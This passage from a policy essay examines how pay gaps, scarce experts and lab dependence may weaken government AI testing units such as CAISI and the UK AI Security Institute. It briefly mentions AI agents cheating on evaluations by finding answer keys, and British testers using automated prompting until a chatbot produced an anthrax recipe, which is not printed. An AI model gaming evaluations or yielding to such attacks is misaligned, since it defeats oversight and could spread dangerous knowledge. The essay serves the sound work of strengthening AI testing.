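| Funding | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan in 2026 | £66 million a year (about $89 million) |
| Staff | Perhaps 30 to 50 | 100 or more |
| Advertised pay for technical staff | $120,579 to $195,200 | £65,000 to £145,000 (about $87,000 to $195,000) |

The American pay range comes from a December 2025 NIST vacancy and the British one from *Misuse Red Team*, a September 2026 job advertisement from the AI Security Institute. The two maximums are almost identical, but Britain had to stretch its rules to reach that level, adding a "technical allowance" of £70,395 to ordinary base pay. The allowance makes up nearly half of the top British salary.

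AI labs pay far more than governments do. Many of the British testers gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies, The New York Times reports. Such packages can cover several years and include shares that may lose value, so the yearly difference in pay is uncertain. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, told Congress in July that testing experts are especially hard to recruit because they could easily earn more in industry, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

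Most new AI experts were already going into industry rather than government before the recent boom. Stanford University's AI Index found that about 71% of new AI PhDs from American and Canadian universities went into industry in 2022, compared with 41% in 2011. These figures are old, and "industry" includes banks and chip makers as well as frontier labs.

The assumption that staff are interchangeable therefore fits CAISI badly. The White House planned to bring in three senior officials, who would make up 6% to 10% of a unit of 30 to 50 people. Replacing staff also takes time. NIST asked for 34 more posts in 2027, with salaries of $143,913 or $169,279 for the scientists and engineers, and expected to lose about a quarter of their first year's work to vacancies.

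CAISI's smaller staff may already be affecting its results. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on its Mythos and Fable models list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that CAISI found. But CAISI may have reported problems privately, and the administration had sidelined it for political reasons, so staffing is only one possible explanation.

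### What an official gains from leniency

In the simple model of an official who wants an industry job, the value of leniency to the official is how much it raises the chance of getting that job, multiplied by the yearly pay gap. A scarcity of experts or employers can change both the chance and the pay gap. All the numbers in the table are illustrative.

| Official | Chance if strict | Chance if lenient | Pay gap | Yearly gain from leniency |
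|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary official | 0.20 | 0.50 | $100,000 | $30,000 |
| Scarce expert whom most employers want anyway | 0.90 | 0.95 | $710,000 | $35,500 |
| Scarce expert facing a few employers who shun strict officials | 0.50 | 0.95 | $710,000 | $319,500 |

The $710,000 gap is the difference between CAISI's top advertised salary and a lab package worth about $905,000 a year. It is seven times the ordinary official's gap, but the expert in the second row gains only 18% more from leniency than the official does, because the labs would probably make the expert an offer anyway. If leniency raised the expert's chances of an offer by less than 4.2 percentage points, the expert would have less financial reason to be lenient than the ordinary official.

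In the third row, the gain is nine times as large as in the second and exceeds the expert's government salary. A shortage of experts therefore makes each of them harder to intimidate, but a shortage of employers gives them more to lose by offending an employer.

To see how the number of labs matters, suppose that each lab independently has a 50% chance of being willing to hire a given expert, and that a strict report on a lab rules out a job there but doesn't affect the expert's chances elsewhere.

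| Labs that hire such experts | Chance of at least one offer | Chance after offending one lab | Yearly gain from leniency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99.9% | 99.8% | about $700 |
| 5 | 96.9% | 93.8% | about $22,000 |
| 3 | 87.5% | 75% | about $89,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 0% | $355,000 |

With three labs, the temptation to be lenient is about three times the ordinary official's, even though the other two labs don't mind what the expert did. The $319,500 case requires more than one lab to hold a strict report against its author. Labs could do so without any agreement if each preferred to avoid a difficult colleague. But they are also rivals, and one might gladly hire the tester who embarrassed another. If strictness makes an expert more attractive to labs overall, as in the skill hypothesis, the expert loses by being lenient.

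The second row of the first table may be too reassuring, because it covers only the effect of leniency on the chance of getting an offer. A lab might offer jobs to strict and lenient testers alike but pay the lenient ones more. For an expert with a 95% chance of an offer, a 10% larger package would be worth an extra $86,000 a year on average. Outsiders would also find this very hard to detect, since they can see where people go to work but rarely what they were offered.

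### Lost staff, model access and shares

A lab can weaken a testing unit by hiring away its testers, even if they were never lenient toward the lab. Hiring five of CAISI's best testers at $905,000 each would cost about $4.5 million a year, less than half of what Congress gives the unit, and the lab would gain five good researchers. The unit would lose at least a tenth of its staff, but a study of the testers' past decisions would find no leniency. Nobody has shown that a lab has hired testers to weaken a unit. But a lab that only wanted good researchers would do the same damage, so intent matters less here than in Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture.

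Movement in the other direction adds capacity. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, for example, used to lead OpenAI's governance team.

An agency can also have a reason to please a lab even if none of its staff want to work there. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute cannot legally compel companies to share their models and relies on their goodwill. They say this arrangement has come under threat. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, Taylor (2026) describes the institute as being in a delicate position as calls for regulation grow louder. A lab may be less open with testers who are about to become its regulators.

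So far this dependence has not kept the institute quiet. It has found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested, and it published findings on Mythos six days after Anthropic announced it. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Mythos for safety testing, and it could have lost that access. But it keeps much of its research private, so outsiders cannot tell whether the unpublished findings are harsher. The New York Times reports that its researchers don't learn how the top models are trained, whereas the institute advertises "privileged access" to companies' development approaches. Both may be true if the companies show it some of their methods but not the most valuable ones.

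Testers can download an open-weight model and examine it without anyone's permission. For example, NIST lists a CAISI assessment of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. American testers may therefore find it easier to be strict about some Chinese models than about the American models whose developers they depend on.

Shares can bias a tester who has no plans to change jobs. Suppose a tester who used to work at a lab still owns $1 million of its shares, and a harsh report would delay a product and lower the shares' value by 5%. The report would cost the tester $50,000, more than the second expert in the model gains from a year of leniency. Lab shares have also risen in value very quickly. Anthropic's value rose from about $4 billion in early 2023 to a possible $900 billion in May 2026, so $10,000 of its shares could have become $2.25 million, before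 dilution by later share sales.

### Convictions and friendships

The same pay gap that makes a lab job tempting also affects who applies to be a tester. Someone who takes $195,000 instead of $905,000 gives up $1.42 million over a two-year stay. Few people would do this just to improve their chances of getting a job they could already have had. Those who become testers probably care a great deal about the work, and if so, a further $35,500 may not sway them. The model treats the wish to do the job properly as a fixed amount, but low public pay may select people who feel it unusually strongly. It may also select people who are already rich from lab shares.

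Experts with strong convictions about AI policy are not necessarily independent of the labs. Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have joined public campaigns to influence AI policy, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (2026). A tester who shares their views and has worked with some of them may too readily believe a friend's assurance that a lab has fixed a problem. In a field this small, an expert with no friends at any lab would be hard to find.

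Scarce experts can also turn against their employers more easily because they can expect other offers. Several have publicly resigned from labs, as Barrett reported in February. Those who stay have more to fear. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed say their dismissals could discourage its staff from raising concerns or working with independent experts, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three AI Safety Researchers* (2026). This is one side of an employment dispute, but if they are right, outside testers may lose some of their best informants even while the labs continue to share their models.

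### Which safeguards survive scarcity

Any safeguard that keeps experts away from the work disrupts it more when there are few experts. A large agency can still function under some rules that would leave a unit of 40 people unable to test a model.

Recusal keeps officials away from decisions in which they have a personal interest, and it works if a testing unit has enough people with the same skill. Suppose a unit has six specialists in biological weapons, of whom two used to work at Anthropic, two at OpenAI and one at Google. If each stays away from a former employer's models, four or five specialists can still test each of those companies' models. If the unit has only one specialist, who came from OpenAI, either nobody qualified checks OpenAI's models for biological weapons risks or the specialist breaks the rule.

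Conflicts of interest involving future employers are harder to handle. American law already bars federal officials from working on matters that would affect a company with which they are negotiating a job. But an expert who would work at any of three labs, and has not contacted any of them, can test all three. A rule that also covered jobs the expert only hopes to get would leave that expert with very little to do. One solution is to let the British institute handle cases where an American tester has a conflict, and vice versa, since the two bodies have already agreed to share research and testing.

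Divestment, or selling the shares that create a conflict, works better when experts are scarce because the expert can keep working. Ian Hogarth, an early investor in Anthropic, sold his stake after he joined the British institute, which he now chairs. He told The New York Times that this was "expensive" but the right choice. Requiring divestment might deter people whose shares are still rising in value, and employees of private companies cannot always sell when they want to. A trust managed by someone else would not help much if the owner knows that it holds only one company's shares. Divestment also does not close the pay gap, because a tester who later joins a lab will get new shares.

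A ban on joining a lab for a year after leaving would cost the expert in the model $710,000, assuming that the best alternative pays a government salary. Some people would refuse to become testers as a result, much as state cooling-off laws reduced the number of candidates for office. The ban would also do little to reduce leniency. For an expert who expects to spend the next five years at a lab, it would remove only a fifth of the reward. A tester who stood to gain $319,500 a year would still gain $1.28 million over the other four years. A wait of a few months could still help by giving the unit time to change test questions that the departing tester knows.

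Secondments, in which one employer lends staff to another, can bring in skills quickly. CAISI has offered guest-researcher arrangements and collaborations with non-profit organisations, according to NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, suggests borrowing staff from other agencies and through a federal programme for temporary assignments, though it considers these piecemeal solutions. The risk of a conflict of interest depends on who lends the person. An employee on loan from a lab may be judging a current employer's product or a direct rival's, while a university researcher has no lab salary to go back to. The nuclear industry's inspectors managed with borrowed staff partly because the staff's employers did not compete for customers. Lab employees could more safely help to build testing equipment and leave the verdicts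 to others.

Higher public pay would reduce both the temptation to be lenient and the shortage of experts. Raising each expert's salary by $200,000 would cut the gain from leniency in the model's worst case from $319,500 to $229,500. Closing the whole pay gap with the labs for 40 people would cost $28.4 million a year before benefits and overheads. That is nearly three times CAISI's regular budget but only about a third of the $84 million that IFP thinks the unit needs. Congressman Jay Obernolte, who sponsored a bill to give CAISI a legal basis and $20 million a year, told Kratsios that the true need was closer to $100 million, FedScoop reports. Federal pay limits are another obstacle. IFP identifies hiring routes that allow salaries above the usual federal maximum, but their caps are still far below lab pay.

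Kratsios instead hopes to attract talented people for temporary "tours of duty". A tour is a smaller sacrifice than a whole career, but nearly everyone on one will be thinking about their next job, and the unit will keep losing people soon after they have learned its methods. A private body such as SAFA could pay market salaries and keep its testers longer, but the labs would fund it. An industry levy set by law, like FINRA's fees, could pay the same salaries without letting a lab withdraw its share after a bad report.

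Guaranteed access to models would not cause the agency to lose expertise, and it is the only one of these measures that would free the agency from having to please a lab. A law could require labs to provide access a fixed number of days before a model's release, to include models they use only internally, and to keep providing access after an unfavourable report. At present, as Transformer points out, the labs have no legal duty even to listen to the American testers. A draft bill that Obernolte wrote with Lori Trahan would require frontier companies to have a licensed auditor, though they could ignore the auditor's advice. Higher pay would still be needed, because access would be much less useful to a unit that had lost the people who know what to look for.

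### AI tools that help test AI

Much of a tester's work is slow reading. According to IFP, evaluators read hundreds of pages of a model's written reasoning to check whether it solved a problem by trying every possible answer, or failed only because the question was faulty. Cheating makes this reading more important, because an agent that finds the answer key can get the same score as one that does the work. CAISI has published research on AI agents that cheat in evaluations.

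AI tools could save most of this time. Suppose a test produces 1,000 attempts, each with 200 pages of reasoning, and a person can read 400 pages a day. Reading everything would take 500 working days. If an AI tool flags the 30 most suspicious attempts, a person can read those in 15 days. The tester should also read a random sample of the attempts the tool passed, because it may have missed something. Reading 50 of them would take another 25 days. If all 50 are fine, the tester can be 95% confident that the tool missed problems in fewer than about 6% of the attempts it passed. This cuts the work from 500 days to 40, but up to about 58 of the 970 attempts the tool passed could still have problems, and one of them could contain the dangerous ability the test was meant to find.

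Automation already helps testers attack AI models. In May, British testers asked a chatbot in various ways how to make anthrax, and it refused. They then used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of prompts, and it eventually gave them a recipe. In September, the institute was recruiting people to develop automated attacks further. Tools like these could let less experienced engineers do work that now takes a specialist, so each departure would do less damage to the unit. But someone still has to design the test, recognise a strange result and know whether the recipe would work.

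The best tools for reading AI reasoning may be frontier models, which come from the labs under test. Testers who rely on them would depend on a lab for their tools as well as for the model they are testing. They would also have to send one lab's confidential results through a rival's system, unless the rival let them run its model on government computers. A model might also miss the same faults as another from its own developer, because the two learned from similar data. Two AI reviewers that each miss 10% of faults would together miss 1% if their mistakes were unrelated, but 10% if they always made the same mistakes.

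Testers can reduce the danger by using reviewers from several developers and by planting known faults to see which ones the reviewers miss. They can also run open-weight models on their own machines, where no company can cut off access. The British institute has priority access to a large government computing programme, which makes this easier. But open-weight models may be less capable, and some, such as GLM-5.2, come from Chinese companies that an American security agency may not want to rely on.

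Governments also get some of their tests from companies. In October 2026 Scale AI, which sells training data to AI developers, published a benchmark called DualChem to help agencies judge the chemistry risks of AI models, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Meta, whose models such a test might cover, bought 49% of Scale in 2025. Meta's stake doesn't mean the benchmark favours Meta, and CAISSI, a small unit, gains a test it might not have had time to write. But CAISSI needs its own chemists to check what the questions leave out, or it will depend on industry's judgment much as the FAA depended on Boeing's engineers.
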